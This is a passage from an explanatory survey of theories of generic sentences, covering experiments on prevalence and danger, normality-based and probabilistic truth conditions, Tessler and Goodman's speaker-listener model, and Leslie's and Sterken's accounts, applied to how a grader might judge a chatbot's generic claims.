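In *Why boys cry and don't cry*, Hoorens, Hermans and Bruckmüller (2026) propose a broader framework, ConStat, in which people by default compare the kind with an alternative. People rely on prevalence in the kind alone only when no alternative comes to mind. The result must then exceed a threshold that varies with the sentence's content and context. ConStat is a theory, not an experiment, and a variable threshold can fit almost any verdict unless someone specifies in advance how much it varies.

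Unlike the percentage rules and Ryu's equation, the framework includes the possibility that people take a generic as a statement of how things should be. Someone who says "boys don't cry" may be telling a boy to stop, in which case the number of boys who cry is irrelevant. Hoorens and colleagues argue that people who agree or disagree with such a norm can seem to be judging whether it is true. A grader has to decide whether the chatbot's sentence reads as a description or a norm before looking for figures.

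In *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?*, Hermans, Schaeken and colleagues (2026), much the same team, directly tested the effect of comparing groups. They showed Belgian psychology students two invented groups of aliens, with a table of how many members of each group had some feature, such as sleeping under trees. The students then rated how justifiable a generic about one of the groups was, from −3 to +3. About 25%, 50% or 75% of that group had the feature. In the other group, the feature was about 20 percentage points more common, equally common or about 20 points less common. Half the features were dangerous. Each student saw all 18 combinations, and the main analysis covered 175 students.

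Prevalence in the group itself had by far the largest effect on the ratings. The average rating was −1.31 when 25% of the group had the feature, −0.16 at 50% and 1.40 at 75%. Comparison with the other group had a small effect: ratings averaged −0.15 when the feature was rarer than in that group and 0.11 when it was more common. Prevalence alone accounted for 66% of the variance in the ratings, and the subtraction formula for less than 1%. Hermans and colleagues point out that they varied the comparison over a narrower range than prevalence, but each percentage point of prevalence still shifted the ratings about eight times as much as a percentage point of difference between the groups.

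This result fits poorly with the idea that people compare groups by default, since the students could see the other group's figures but made little use of them. It also fits poorly with the finding that people accept generics at 10%, because the average student didn't find a generic justifiable even at 50%. However, Cimpian and colleagues asked whether a sentence was true, while Hermans and colleagues later asked whether it was a justifiable conclusion from a table of numbers. The later question is closer to a grader's job of checking a sentence against data, so the result suggests that graders shouldn't ignore percentages just because no single cut-off works.

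In the alien experiment, danger had less effect than the mosquito example suggests. Sarah-Jane Leslie has proposed that people generalize more readily from striking properties, and earlier experiments had found that danger mattered most at low prevalence. Here it made a difference only at about 50% prevalence, where ratings averaged −0.09 for dangerous features and −0.23 for harmless ones. Hermans and colleagues suggest that people turn to other considerations when prevalence alone doesn't make the answer clear. The evidence for this pattern is thin, because it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052) when they left out 28 students who had guessed what the experiment was varying.

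Sentences such as "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" can't show how danger alone affects people's acceptance of a generic, because the property is also distinctive of mosquitoes. Hermans and colleagues separated danger from distinctiveness, but they tested no prevalence below about 25%, and under 1% of mosquitoes carry the virus. In three experiments with invented kinds, Mirabile and colleagues found that danger makes people readier to accept a generic, though they think earlier work may have overestimated the effect. If a chatbot writes that a drug "causes" a rare but dangerous side effect, the danger alone is weak grounds for marking the sentence true.

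## Truth standards based on normal cases and on probability

Prevalence, cue validity and danger help predict which generics people will accept, but predicting acceptance is different from setting a standard of truth. To find such a standard, semanticists, who study what sentences mean, have worked out the logical form of generics and asked what would make a sentence of that form true. Some base the standard on what is normal for a kind, and others on probability.

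### The silent operator Gen

In 1975 the philosopher David Lewis analyzed adverbs such as "always" and "usually" as linking two conditions. On his analysis, "birds usually fly" has three parts:

Usually x [bird(x)] [flies(x)]

The first bracket, the restrictor, gives the things the sentence is about. The second, the scope, gives the property it attributes to them. "Birds fly" has no adverb, so many semanticists assume a silent one, Gen:

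Gen x [bird(x)] [flies(x)]

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this form to separate the two readings of "typhoons arise in this part of the Pacific". One has typhoons in the restrictor:

Gen x [typhoon(x)] [x arises in this part of the Pacific]

The other has situations in the restrictor:

Gen s [s is in this part of the Pacific] [typhoons arise in s]

The form doesn't specify what Gen means. The truth of a generic can't depend only on how many of the kind's present members have the property, because a generic can be false even when all of them do. Suppose all the current judges of the US Supreme Court happen to have prime Social Security numbers. "Supreme Court judges have a prime Social Security number" still sounds false, because the pattern is a coincidence. The linguist Ariel Cohen devised this example. *Genericity* (Cohen, 2022) pairs it with an opposite case, in which it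 is true that the members of a club help each other in emergencies even though no emergency has ever happened.

Many semanticists conclude that Gen covers possible situations as well as actual ones. Ralston, in *Generic Explanations for Generics*, objects that no known language has a spoken word for Gen, and proposes doing without it. On his view, "Supreme Court judges" refers to past and future judges as well as present ones, and some of those have other numbers. He calls "American presidents are male" misleading at best, although every president so far has been a man. A grader who found no exception in a list of presidents would still have reason to object to that sentence.

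### What is normal for a kind

Nicholas Asher, Michael Morreau and Francis Jeffry Pelletier developed the best-known standard based on normality in the 1990s. A generic is true, on their account, if each member of the kind would have the property were things to go as normally as possible for it. A dog that lost a leg in an accident is no counterexample to "dogs have four legs", because it would have had four if things had gone normally. Asher and Pelletier (2012), in *More Truths about Generic Truth*, give the logical form of "dogs bark" as follows, with ⇒ standing here for "if so, then normally":

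For every x: dog(x) ⇒ barks(x)

What is normal depends on the kind named in the sentence. To evaluate "penguins don't fly" for a penguin called Opus, we consider situations in which he is a normal penguin, and he doesn't fly in those. To evaluate "birds fly", we consider situations in which he is a normal bird. He flies in those, although he is a very abnormal penguin. Both generics can therefore be true.

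This standard gives the accepted verdict on five of the seven test sentences. It makes "dogs are mammals" and "birds fly" true. It makes "ducks are female", "books are paperbacks" and "humans are right-handed" false, because drakes, hardbacks and left-handed people are all normal. Prevalence was little help with these three false sentences, so this standard has an advantage over counting.

The normal-case theory fails on "ducks lay eggs" and "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus". Drakes never lay eggs but are still normal ducks, and it isn't normal for a mosquito to carry the virus. Leslie (2007), in *Generics and the Structure of the Mind*, points out that the theory seems to support the opposite generic, "mosquitoes don't carry the West Nile virus".

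A grader would also need a way to determine what is normal. Cohen objects that these theories have no independent definition of normality, as do Mirabile and colleagues. If the only reason for calling a white raven abnormal is that ravens are black, the grader must already accept that ravens are black before applying the standard. Asher and Pelletier accept that the notion is flexible. "Turtles live to be 100" is true if a normal life is one in which nothing goes wrong for the turtle, but false if a normal life is the usual one, since most turtles die within hours of hatching. They regard this flexibility as a virtue because context usually indicates which sense is meant. However, two graders can agree on all the facts about turtles and still disagree about whether the sentence is true.

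### Restricting the sentence to some members

Pelletier and Asher originally answered the duck problem in 1997 by interpreting "ducks lay eggs" as a claim about female ducks. Semanticists call this domain restriction. Female ducks are a natural subkind of ducks, and a normal female duck lays eggs.

It is hard to say when a generic's domain may be restricted and when it may not. If a sentence about ducks can be about females only, then "ducks are female" should be true as well, and restricting the domain to drakes would make "ducks don't lay eggs" true. Leslie adds the example "dogs are poodles", since poodles are clearly a natural subkind of dogs. Restriction also can't explain why the sentence about mosquitoes and West Nile virus is true, because no natural subkind of mosquitoes is normally infected.

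The experimental evidence is mostly against domain restriction, though it is not conclusive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment in which Cimpian, Gelman and Brandone (2010) compared kinds in which only one sex had a property with kinds in which half the members had it regardless of sex. If people accept "ducks lay eggs" because they silently restrict it to females, they should prefer the generic when the property is sex-linked, since only then does the property pick out a subkind to which they could restrict the sentence. Participants showed no such preference. The encyclopedia also counts the finding about Quacky against domain restriction, because people who had restricted the egg-laying sentence to females should not have thought an arbitrary duck more likely to lay eggs than to be female.

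Some evidence, however, supports domain restriction, including work by Lazaridou-Chatzigoga and Stockall (2013) that the encyclopedia cites. When Tessler and Goodman asked people what percentage of various animals lay eggs, some answered 100% for birds such as robins, perhaps because they were thinking only of females. People may read these sentences differently, and an average across participants would then hide the ones who do restrict the domain.

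### Asher and Pelletier's repair

Asher and Pelletier later replaced the restriction to females with a restriction to alternatives. The alternatives to a property are the other properties that the speaker is contrasting with it. For laying eggs, these are other ways of producing young, and "ducks lay eggs" becomes:

For every x: (duck(x) and x lays eggs, bears live young or reproduces in some other way) ⇒ x lays eggs

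In words, a duck that produces young in any of these ways normally does so by laying eggs. Male ducks are excluded because they neither lay eggs nor bear young. For "ducks are female", the alternatives are being female and being male. These cover every duck, so the restriction excludes none and the sentence remains false.

The repair depends on choosing the right alternatives, and Asher and Pelletier admit that they "cheated, like many others" by picking a suitable set. They suggest that the surrounding text often supplies one. If a paragraph begins with the claim that farm animals reproduce in different ways and continues "cows bear live young, ducks lay eggs", the alternatives are obvious. A grader who sees only a single sentence has much less information for choosing them. The repair also limits which ducks count, so it still faces the difficulty raised by the experiments on domain restriction.

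For "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", Asher and Pelletier add a second generalization, over circumstances. A normal mosquito normally carries the virus in circumstances suitable for picking it up. The sentence then means roughly that mosquitoes *can* carry the virus. So that a generic isn't true whenever something is merely possible, they require that the circumstances could plausibly happen to any mosquito and would normally be enough to cause the infection.

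Those requirements look too weak. Any dog could lose a leg in an accident, and this reliably leaves a four-legged dog with three, yet "dogs have three legs" is false. Asher and Pelletier are unsure how far the method extends to sentences about states, such as "Australian snakes are poisonous". A grader can still use the method to judge the mosquito sentence, by sensibly asking whether mosquitoes can pick up the virus in the ordinary course of their lives.

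### Several ways of being normal

The philosopher Bernhard Nickel starts from a different problem. "Elephants live in Africa and Asia" is true, but no normal elephant lives on both continents, and the two continents can't each have most of the elephants. Sterken's review of Nickel's book *Between Logic and the World* gives his solution, leaving out the part about possible situations. A generic is true if there is a way of being normal, in the respect the sentence is about, such that every member normal in that way has the property. Living in Africa is one way for an elephant to be normal with respect to habitat, and living in Asia is another.

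The phrase about respects is meant to separate the duck sentences. "Ducks lay eggs" concerns how ducks produce young, while "ducks are female" concerns their sex, so the sentences are about different sets of normal ducks. We therefore can't infer that ducks are female from the fact that every egg-layer is. But Nickel's formula alone would still make "ducks are female" true, since being female seems to be one way of being a normal duck with respect to sex.

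Nickel faces the same difficulty with "mammals lay eggs", which his account makes true because platypuses and echidnas lay eggs. He accepts this result and argues that the sentence only seems false, because it misleadingly suggests that mammals have no other way of producing young. As evidence, he notes that "mammals don't lay eggs" isn't clearly true either. Sterken doubts that this explanation works in general. Nickel also accepts a rule that whatever is generically true of a subkind is generically true of the larger kind. By that rule, "penguins are flightless" implies "birds are flightless", which people reject. A grader who followed Nickel would have to mark many such sentences true but misleading.

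His answer to the complaint about defining normality is more useful. It makes a generic's truth depend on why members have a property, not how many do. "Sea turtles live 80 years" is true although few hatchlings live that long, because natural selection explains the lifespan of those that do. Which explanations count depends on what the speaker is interested in. "Dobermans have pointy ears" is false as biology but true as a description of how people make Dobermans look. A grader can often look up such an explanation, but not normality itself.

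### Cohen's probabilities

Cohen treats generics as statements of probability, without appealing to normality. He says a generic can have either of two readings, both of which use alternatives as Asher and Pelletier later did. In the formulas for these readings, K is the kind, F is the property, Alt(F) is the set of alternatives to F (including F itself) and Alt(K) is the set of alternative kinds.

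- Absolute reading: P(F | K and some property in Alt(F)) > 0.5
- Relative reading: P(F | K and some property in Alt(F)) > P(F | some kind in Alt(K) and some property in Alt(F))

"Ducks lay eggs" is true on the absolute reading, because a randomly chosen duck that produces young in any way is almost certain to lay eggs. The mosquito sentence is false on that reading but true on the relative one, because a random mosquito is more likely to carry the virus than a random insect is. Cohen treats "Frenchmen eat horsemeat" the same way, because a random Frenchman may be unlikely to eat horsemeat but is more likely to eat it than a random person of another nationality.

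Speakers can use stress to show which reading they intend. According to *Generics and Alternatives*, stress on the property goes with the absolute reading and stress on the kind with the relative one. A chatbot's written text has no stress, so a grader has to rely on context, such as whether the paragraph compares nationalities.

Cohen bases the probabilities on possible futures in which the property stays about as common as it has been over a period around the present, not simply on a count of present members. The Supreme Court sentence is false because future judges would probably have other kinds of numbers.

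These conditions would still make some false generics true. More than 80% of chickens are female, because farmers kill most male chicks at birth, but "chickens are female" is false. Cohen therefore adds a homogeneity constraint, which requires the condition to hold within every psychologically salient part of the kind. Sex is a salient way to divide chickens, and the condition fails for males. Similarly, "people are over three years old" is false because the condition fails for the youngest age group.

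With the homogeneity constraint, Cohen can match all seven accepted verdicts. "Books are paperbacks" and "humans are right-handed" both pass the absolute condition, but they fail homogeneity if we divide books by binding and humans by handedness. The verdicts then depend on which divisions count as salient, and Leslie uses dogs to show why this is a problem. If we may divide dogs by their number of legs, "dogs have four legs" is false because it fails for the three-legged ones. If we may not divide them this way, "dogs have three legs" is true on the relative reading, because three-legged dogs survive with human help and three-legged wolves rarely survive. "Lions have manes" also fails if sex is a salient division, although people accept it.

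The experiment by Cimpian, Gelman and Brandone also bears on homogeneity, though they did not design it to test that. Adults readily accepted generics about properties that only one salient part of the kind had.

### Counterexamples to the relative reading

Leslie's best-known counterexample is "humans are autistic". Humans are more likely to be autistic than other mammals, so the sentence should be true on the relative reading. *Generics and Alternatives* considers ruling it out with a further condition, that a generic is inappropriate if only members of the kind could have any of the alternative properties. Only humans can be autistic, and only books can be paperbacks or hardbacks, so "humans are autistic" and "books are paperbacks" would both be inappropriate. The condition doesn't rule out "humans are blind", another of Leslie's examples, because other mammals can be blind.

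Her flea example shows that the relative reading can also be too strict. Suppose that 0.1% of mosquitoes and 0.2% of fleas carry the West Nile virus, and that no other insects do. If fleas make up a tenth of all non-mosquito insects, a random non-mosquito has a 0.02% chance of carrying the virus, and the mosquito sentence is true. If the flea population grows until fleas are more than half of those insects, the chance passes 0.1% and the sentence becomes false, even though people could still catch the virus from mosquitoes as before.

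Asher and Pelletier add that the relative reading sets no minimum proportion. If one mosquito in ten billion carried the virus and no other insect did, the generic would be true on this reading, although they would call that mosquito a statistical freak. "US governors are bodybuilders" would also have been true while Arnold Schwarzenegger was governor of California, since one in fifty is a much higher rate than in the general population. They find the absolute reading too weak as well, because it would make "cats have tails" true if 50.05% of cats had tails.

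In Nickel's counterexample, a larger share of the Dutch than of the French or Germans are excellent sailors, but most Dutch sailors are terrible. "Dutchmen are good sailors" then seems false, though the relative condition holds. *Generics and Alternatives* suggests comparing the best Dutch sailors with the best elsewhere, the middling with the middling and the worst with the worst. On that reading the sentence is false here, because the worst Dutch sailors don't compare well with the worst elsewhere. A grader would need to know how skill varies within each country, not only how many people are excellent.

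The same paper then gives a causal version of the relative reading, on which a generic is true if belonging to the kind makes the property significantly more likely when other causes are held fixed. The paper marks "Chinese speak Mandarin" as doubtful, even though a large share of Chinese people speak it. Among people who live in China and talk mostly with others there, being Chinese may add little to the chance of speaking Mandarin. The causal version is a good check on claims about nationalities and other social groups, where the obvious comparison often mixes up several causes. It doesn't settle the hardest cases, though, because "significantly" might exclude "humans are autistic", but the difference between mosquitoes and other insects is at least as small.

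### A model of speakers and listeners

Tessler and Goodman keep the idea that a generic is true when prevalence is above a threshold, but they don't fix the threshold. Their model is Bayesian, which means that it represents beliefs as probabilities and updates them on new information. It has three ingredients:

- An uncertain threshold, θ. The generic is literally true if the prevalence p is greater than θ, but the listener doesn't know θ and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely.
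- A prevalence prior, P(p). This is what the listener expects before hearing the sentence, based on how common the property is in other kinds.
- A speaker's choice. The speaker knows p and either says the generic or stays silent, depending on which would give the listener a better idea of p.

A listener who hears the generic updates as follows, where [p > θ] is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if not:

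L(p, θ | generic) ∝ [p > θ] × P(θ) × P(p)

Adding up over all values of θ gives L(p | generic), the probability the listener now assigns to p. After silence the listener still has the prior, P(p). The probability that the speaker chooses the generic is therefore:

S(generic | p) = L(p | generic)^λ / (L(p | generic)^λ + P(p)^λ)

The exponent λ represents how consistently the speaker picks the better option. Tessler and Goodman use S to predict the share of people who will endorse a sentence.

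Consider "robins lay eggs" with λ = 1. Suppose that egg-laying has a prevalence of 0.5 in 20% of animal kinds, since only the females lay, and 0 in the rest. Before hearing the generic, the listener gives a probability of 0.2 to the correct prevalence for robins, which is 0.5. The generic can't be true at a prevalence of 0, so hearing it raises that probability to 1. Endorsement is 1 / (1 + 0.2) = 0.83.

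For "robins are female", the prevalence is 0.5 in every kind. The listener assigns probability 1 to the right prevalence with or without hearing the generic, so endorsement is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. The two sentences have the same prevalence and differ only in how much the listener learns from them.

A little algebra gives a shorter formula. With all thresholds equally likely, the chance that θ is below p is simply p, so L(p | generic) equals p × P(p) / m, where m is the average prevalence across kinds. Substituting this into the speaker's formula gives:

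S(generic | p) = p^λ / (p^λ + m^λ)

Endorsement rises above one half exactly when the property is more common in the kind than on average across kinds. The ratio p / m also connects the model to cue validity. By Bayes' rule, learning that something has the property multiplies the probability that it belongs to the kind by p / m. In the toy case, m is 0.1 for laying eggs, so learning that an animal lays eggs makes it five times as likely to be a robin, while learning that it is female leaves that probability unchanged.

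The table applies this formula to the seven test sentences. The prevalences and averages are round numbers for illustration. Tessler and Goodman estimated the value of λ, 2.47, from people's answers.

| Sentence | p | m | Endorsement, λ = 1 | Endorsement, λ = 2.47 | Accepted verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs are mammals | 1 | 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.95 | True |
| Birds fly | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.95 | True |
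| Ducks lay eggs | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.98 | True |
| Ducks are female | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | False |
| Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus | 0.003 | 0.0003 | 0.91 | 1.00 | True |
| Books are paperbacks | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.99 | False |
| Humans are right-handed | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.81 | False |

The last two rows depend on what books and humans are compared with. The table compares books with other printed things, few of which are paperbacks, and humans with animals that are evenly split between right and left. If we instead compared one type of book with other types, or one nationality with others, p and m would be about equal and endorsement would be about 0.5. People tend to reject "Canadians are right-handed", but 0.5 is still not a clear rejection. That value fits "ducks are female" better, since people's average rating of that sentence was only slightly negative.

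The model also explains why people avoid some generics that are true of a few members. Some kangaroos may have spots, but in most kinds with spots nearly every member has them. Suppose that 75% of kinds have no spotted members, 5% have a prevalence of 0.05 and 20% have a prevalence of 1. A listener who hears "kangaroos have spots" will be almost certain that all kangaroos do. If the speaker knows that the prevalence among kangaroos is 0.05, endorsement is only 0.20 at λ = 1 and 0.03 at λ = 2.47. The model thus accounts for the false belief that a reader would form, which a grader should care about.

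### How well the model fits people's judgments

Tessler and Goodman tested the model on 30 generics about animals. Ninety-six people agreed or disagreed with each sentence, and 57 people estimated what percentage of various animals had each property. These estimates supplied both the property's prevalence in the animal named in the sentence and the prior. The table shows how much of the variation in endorsement each model explained.

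| Model | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Prevalence alone | 51% |
| Prevalence and cue validity | 73% |
| Speaker and listener, one fixed threshold | 93% |
| Speaker and listener, uncertain threshold | 99.8% |

Prevalence did worst in the middle of its range, explaining about 1% of the variance in endorsement for the 15 sentences with prevalences between 16% and 64%. The fixed-threshold model did far better but could predict only three levels of endorsement. It predicted 90% agreement with both "tigers eat people" and "peacocks have beautiful feathers", but 69% of people agreed with the first and 99% with the second.

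The 99.8% is impressive, but Tessler and Goodman calculated it on answers they had also used to fit the model, so it doesn't show how well the model predicts answers to new sentences. They did check that the fitting hadn't distorted people's percentages, for example by assuming that all mosquitoes carry malaria. All the sentences were about animals, and it is fairly clear which other kinds to compare an animal with.

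Experiments with familiar animals could only measure what people already believed, so the researchers also tested habitual sentences, for which they could set the frequency. When people read that someone had done an activity three times in the past year, they were willing to say that the person "climbs mountains", less willing to say "hikes", and unwilling to say "runs". Frequency alone explained only about a third of the variance in these judgments, which supports the idea that people judge a frequency against what is usual for the activity.

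The model handles Leslie's flea example, because m is an average over kinds and a larger flea population doesn't add a kind. "Humans are autistic" is a harder case. If we compare humans with other animals, m is close to zero and the sentence is true under the model. The lone infected mosquito raises the same problem if the listener is certain that no other insect carries the virus. If the listener thinks other kinds might carry it at even a very low rate, m is larger than one in ten billion and the sentence is false under the model.

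A grader could use the formula as a rough check by finding the prevalence in the kind and the average in comparable kinds. But a low score can mean either that the sentence would mislead the listener, as with the kangaroos, or that p is below average for some harmless reason. A score of 0.5 can mean that the listener would learn nothing new. "Robins are female" gets 0.5 for that reason, not because it is half true. The formula fits people's answers when it uses their own estimates of prevalence. A grader who enters measured prevalence instead is checking whether a well-informed speaker would say the sentence, which is closer to fact-checking, but Tessler and Goodman did not test this.

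## Truth standards based on kinds, cognition and context

Theories based on normality and theories based on probability are both attempts to find one rule that connects a generic with facts about the members of a kind. Sarah-Jane Leslie, whose counterexamples challenge both, thinks the rule depends on the sort of property the sentence mentions, because the human mind treats some properties differently from others.

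### The mind's default way of generalizing

Leslie holds that people have a basic way of generalizing about kinds, which babies probably have before they learn any language, and that generics put its results into words. Quantifiers such as "all" and "most" express generalizations that demand more of the mind. *Do ducks lay eggs* gives her conditions in order. People judge "Ks are F" true in any of these cases, and a later one matters only if the earlier ones fail:

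1. F is characteristic of Ks.
2. F is striking, and some Ks are F.
3. The majority of Ks are F.

Leslie counts a property as characteristic if it concerns, for example, how the kind reproduces, how it nurtures its young or which physical features identify it. For a tool or machine, the characteristic property is its function. Striking properties are often horrific or appalling.

These conditions alone would make "books are paperbacks" and "humans are right-handed" true, because both properties belong to a majority, so Leslie also considers the exceptions. A tick without Lyme disease is a negative exception, because it merely lacks the disease. Hardcover books and left-handed people are positive exceptions, because they have an equally salient and concrete property instead. Accepting "books are paperbacks" would seem to overlook the hardcovers.

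With this addition, the theory gives the accepted verdict on all seven test sentences. "Ducks lay eggs" is true because laying eggs is how ducks reproduce, and drakes merely don't lay. "Ducks are female" is false because being female is neither characteristic nor striking, and the exceptions are male. The mosquito sentence is true because carrying the virus is striking and some mosquitoes do carry it. Cohen mentions a further requirement, that the vast majority of uninfected mosquitoes would be disposed to carry the virus in the right circumstances. The theory can also explain why "bees are sterile", an example from Valtonen, is false although over 90% of bees are sterile, since a fertile queen is a very conspicuous exception.

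It isn't always clear which exceptions are positive. White is as concrete a color as black, yet "ravens are black" is true even though some ravens are white. Leslie could reply that white isn't a salient color for ravens because so few are white. But then the theory again depends partly on prevalence, and a grader would have to know how rare an alternative must be before it can be ignored. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this part of the proposal needs more experiments.

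Leslie also argues that Gen is not a quantifier, because quantifiers are sensitive only to numbers. Whether "most ducks are female" is true depends only on how many ducks are female and how many aren't. If every female duck laid eggs, the number of ducks that lay eggs would equal the number that are female, so statements using "most", "some" or any other ordinary quantifier would have the same truth value for both properties. But people would presumably still accept "ducks lay eggs" and reject "ducks are female".

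### Evidence from children, and its limits

If generics express a default, children should learn them easily, even though no known language has a spoken word for Gen. Leslie, quoted in *Generics in Context* (Sterken, 2015), says that children first use generics at about two, significantly before they first use quantifiers. Preschool children also accept "birds lay eggs" and reject "birds are girls", so they can handle one of the pairs that semanticists find hardest.

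The mistakes people make with quantifiers are more interesting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several:

- Preschool children who speak English, Mandarin or Quechua often judge a sentence with "all", "most" or "some" as though it were a generic.
- Adults tend to accept "all ducks lay eggs" despite knowing that drakes don't.
- Adults and preschool children often remember a quantified sentence as a generic, but they don't remember generics as quantified sentences.

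Leslie's explanation is that people fall back on their default way of generalizing when a quantifier requires a harder one. This would also explain why languages don't have a word for Gen, since people don't need a signal to generalize the way they would anyway.

The developmental findings are good evidence that generics are easy, but they give less support to Leslie's three conditions, because a different theory could explain the same ease. Sterken thinks that the content of a generic depends on context, as the content of "that" does. On her view, children only need to work out what a speaker intends, not learn a fixed meaning of Gen. They begin to work out speakers' intentions at 9 to 12 months. Someone who has forgotten whether the original sentence had "all" or "most" could use a generic to report the gist, just as a person who has forgotten which child took a cookie can say that someone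 took it. Researchers also disagree about whether adults who accept "all ducks lay eggs" are silently excluding drakes.

Cohen finds the conditions too complicated for sentences that seem so clear and simple. Leslie replies by separating what a generic means from the facts that make it true, so a speaker can understand the sentence without knowing the conditions. Cohen finds this distinction hard to make sense of.

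The condition about striking properties has also received mixed support. Hermans and colleagues found only a small effect of danger in their alien experiment, though they did not test very low prevalence. Tessler and Goodman's model needs no special condition for danger. If people expect dangerous properties to be rare in most kinds, the average prevalence they expect across kinds is low, and the model predicts that they will accept a generic about a dangerous property even when few members of the kind have it.

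Leslie's conditions predict well which generics readers will accept, but a grader who uses them as a standard of truth must also assume that readers are right. Leslie describes how people generalize, and a default way of generalizing can be useful without being accurate. For example, treating every mosquito as a possible carrier is sensible for someone deciding whether to wear long sleeves, even if it is a poor guide to how many mosquitoes are infected.

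### Properties of the kind itself

David Liebesman treats "tigers are striped" as a statement about the kind itself, like "dodos are extinct". He thinks so many semanticists have failed to analyze Gen because "it doesn't exist".

Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Generic Excluded Middle*, describes the advantages of this view before arguing against it. The view gives one analysis for both types of sentence and explains why no language has a spoken Gen. It also makes sense of "mosquitoes are widespread and irritating". Only a kind can be widespread, so if the sentence has a single subject, the kind must also be irritating.

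"Cats lick themselves", which is about each cat and not the kind, remains a problem. Greg Carlson met the same difficulty in 1977 with "cats like themselves". He introduced an operator, G′, that turns a property of individuals into a property of kinds:

G′(likes itself)(cats)

This is true if individual cats like themselves with enough regularity. Carlson declined to say how much is enough, because he thought semantics didn't have to settle that any more than it has to settle whether John is red. The operator gives the right meaning, but it brings back the kind of hidden structure that Liebesman wants to remove. "Lions that see a gazelle chase it" raises a similar problem, because "it" has to refer to a different gazelle for each lion.

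Kirkpatrick's own argument concerns sentences of the form "either Fs are G or Fs are not G". For example, if "ducks are female" attributes a property to the kind, then "ducks are not female" denies that the kind has it. A thing either has a property or lacks it, so "either ducks are female or ducks are not female" must be true. But neither generic seems true, since about half of ducks are female. Kirkpatrick argues that the kind view can avoid this result only by bringing back a quantifier or by accepting implausible claims about kinds.

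Kirkpatrick's argument depends on how we read "ducks are not female". If it means only "it is not true that ducks are female", the "either ... or" sentence is fine. The argument requires the more natural reading, in which "ducks are not female" is itself a general claim about ducks.

Some theories that keep Gen fail the same test. If Gen meant "some", one half of such a sentence would be true of any kind that has members. If it meant "most", both halves could be false only when the members split exactly evenly. If it meant "all", both halves would be false whenever the members differed. When a grader marks a generic false, that doesn't make its negative counterpart true. A chatbot corrected for writing "ducks are female" would still be wrong to write "ducks are not female".

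The kind view gives a grader no way to decide which generics are false. Cohen points out that it could fit every example, because one can always say that a kind has the property or doesn't. It doesn't explain why eating horsemeat would be a property of the kind Frenchman while being female is not a property of the kind primary school teacher. A grader who adopted Liebesman's logical form would still need another theory to judge whether a generic is true.

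For some generics, however, it seems right to look past the individual cases. Carlson imagines a supermarket that sells bananas for $0.49 a pound until the manager raises the price to $1.00. "Bananas sell for $1.00 a pound" becomes true immediately, before anyone has bought a banana at that price. Greenberg and Cohen add cashiers who keep charging $0.49 by mistake, so that "Bananas sell for $0.49 a pound" is also true in a sense. A grader checking a claim about prices, laws or the rules of a game would usually look up the rule, but a customer who asks what bananas cost at that shop may want to know what the cashier will charge.

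### Letting the context decide

Sterken bases her theory on differences like this one. She denies that generics share one distinctive kind of content, and compares Gen to the word "that", which can refer to a different object each time someone uses it. Gen likewise expresses different generalizations in different contexts. The context can change how many members must fit the claim (all, most or some) and which members or situations the claim covers.

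"Cats are black" shows the first kind of change. A parent who says it to teach a toddler what cats are like seems to be claiming that all cats are black, which is false. But if a pupil says it when a teacher asks what colors cats are, the answer seems to require only that some cats are black, so it is true.

Even the coincidence about Supreme Court justices can support a true generic in an unusual enough context. In Sterken's version, the justices all happen to have even Social Security numbers, and two friends are planning a party where the guests' numbers must add up to an even total. One friend says that Supreme Court justices have even Social Security numbers. The people Sterken asked judged this to be true.

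Her best case is "mammals lay eggs". A biologist comparing birds with other animals can truly say that birds lay eggs and that mammals lay eggs too, because platypuses do. A mother teaching her child about animals can truly say that mammals don't lay eggs. We wouldn't say the two women disagree, which suggests they are making different claims. The difference disappears if we add an adverb, since "typically, mammals lay eggs" is false in both conversations.

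The example also counts against Nickel, who thinks "mammals lay eggs" is true in both conversations but can sound false because it wrongly suggests that mammals have no other way of reproducing. If that were right, "mammals give birth to live young" should sound false for the same reason, and it doesn't.

Sterken adapts a rule from the philosopher Jeffrey King to say what fixes the content. A generic expresses generalization g in a context if:

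1. the speaker intends it to express g, and
2. a competent, attentive and reasonable hearer who knew what the participants take for granted would know that the speaker intends g.

The first condition is hard to apply to a chatbot, which may not intend anything. A grader can still apply something like the second by asking what generalization a reasonable reader would find in the sentence, given the user's question. By that test, "cats are black" is acceptable in a list that answers "what colors do cats come in?" but wrong as an answer to "what do cats look like?"

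### Does context allow too much?

If Gen can mean almost anything, it is hard to explain why any generic is plainly false. "Primes are odd" is false because 2 is prime, but "generally, primes are odd" is true, so the view has to explain why the first sentence doesn't usually mean the same as the second. Sterken answers that people usually discuss prime numbers in mathematical contexts, where the standards are strict and one exception is enough to make the generic false. But if a student were looking for the primes among some numbers on a blackboard, "primes are odd" could be a true and helpful hint.

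That reply works less well for "ravens are white" and "tigers don't have stripes", two examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that seem false whatever the speaker intends. Sterken concedes that her account needs more detail, but argues that it is no worse off than theories of "every". Someone who says at a party that every beer is in the bucket doesn't mean every beer in the world, and nobody has a complete theory of how hearers know which beers are meant. This is a fair defense of her account as semantics, but it doesn't help a grader much. If graders can count a sentence as true by imagining a more favorable context, they will excuse too many errors.

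Lee and Nguyen, in *What's Positive and Negative about Generics*, agree that the meaning of Gen depends on context but argue that it must always be upward monotone and non-symmetric. A quantifier is upward monotone if a true sentence containing it stays true when a broader property replaces the original one. For example, if most cats are black, then most cats are dark. This requirement excludes "no" and "few". A quantifier is symmetric if swapping its two terms keeps a true sentence true. "Some" is symmetric, because if some cats are black, then some black things are cats. The second requirement excludes "some", the meaning Sterken gives Gen in the pupil's answer about cats. "All" and "most" meet both requirements, so the requirements alone do not determine which quantifier Gen expresses.

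Alternatively, context may change people's judgments of a generic without changing what the sentence means. This could happen if people judge generics by rules of thumb that give different answers in different conversations. The grader would still need to read the surrounding conversation, but would have less reason to treat every change in judgment as a change in truth.

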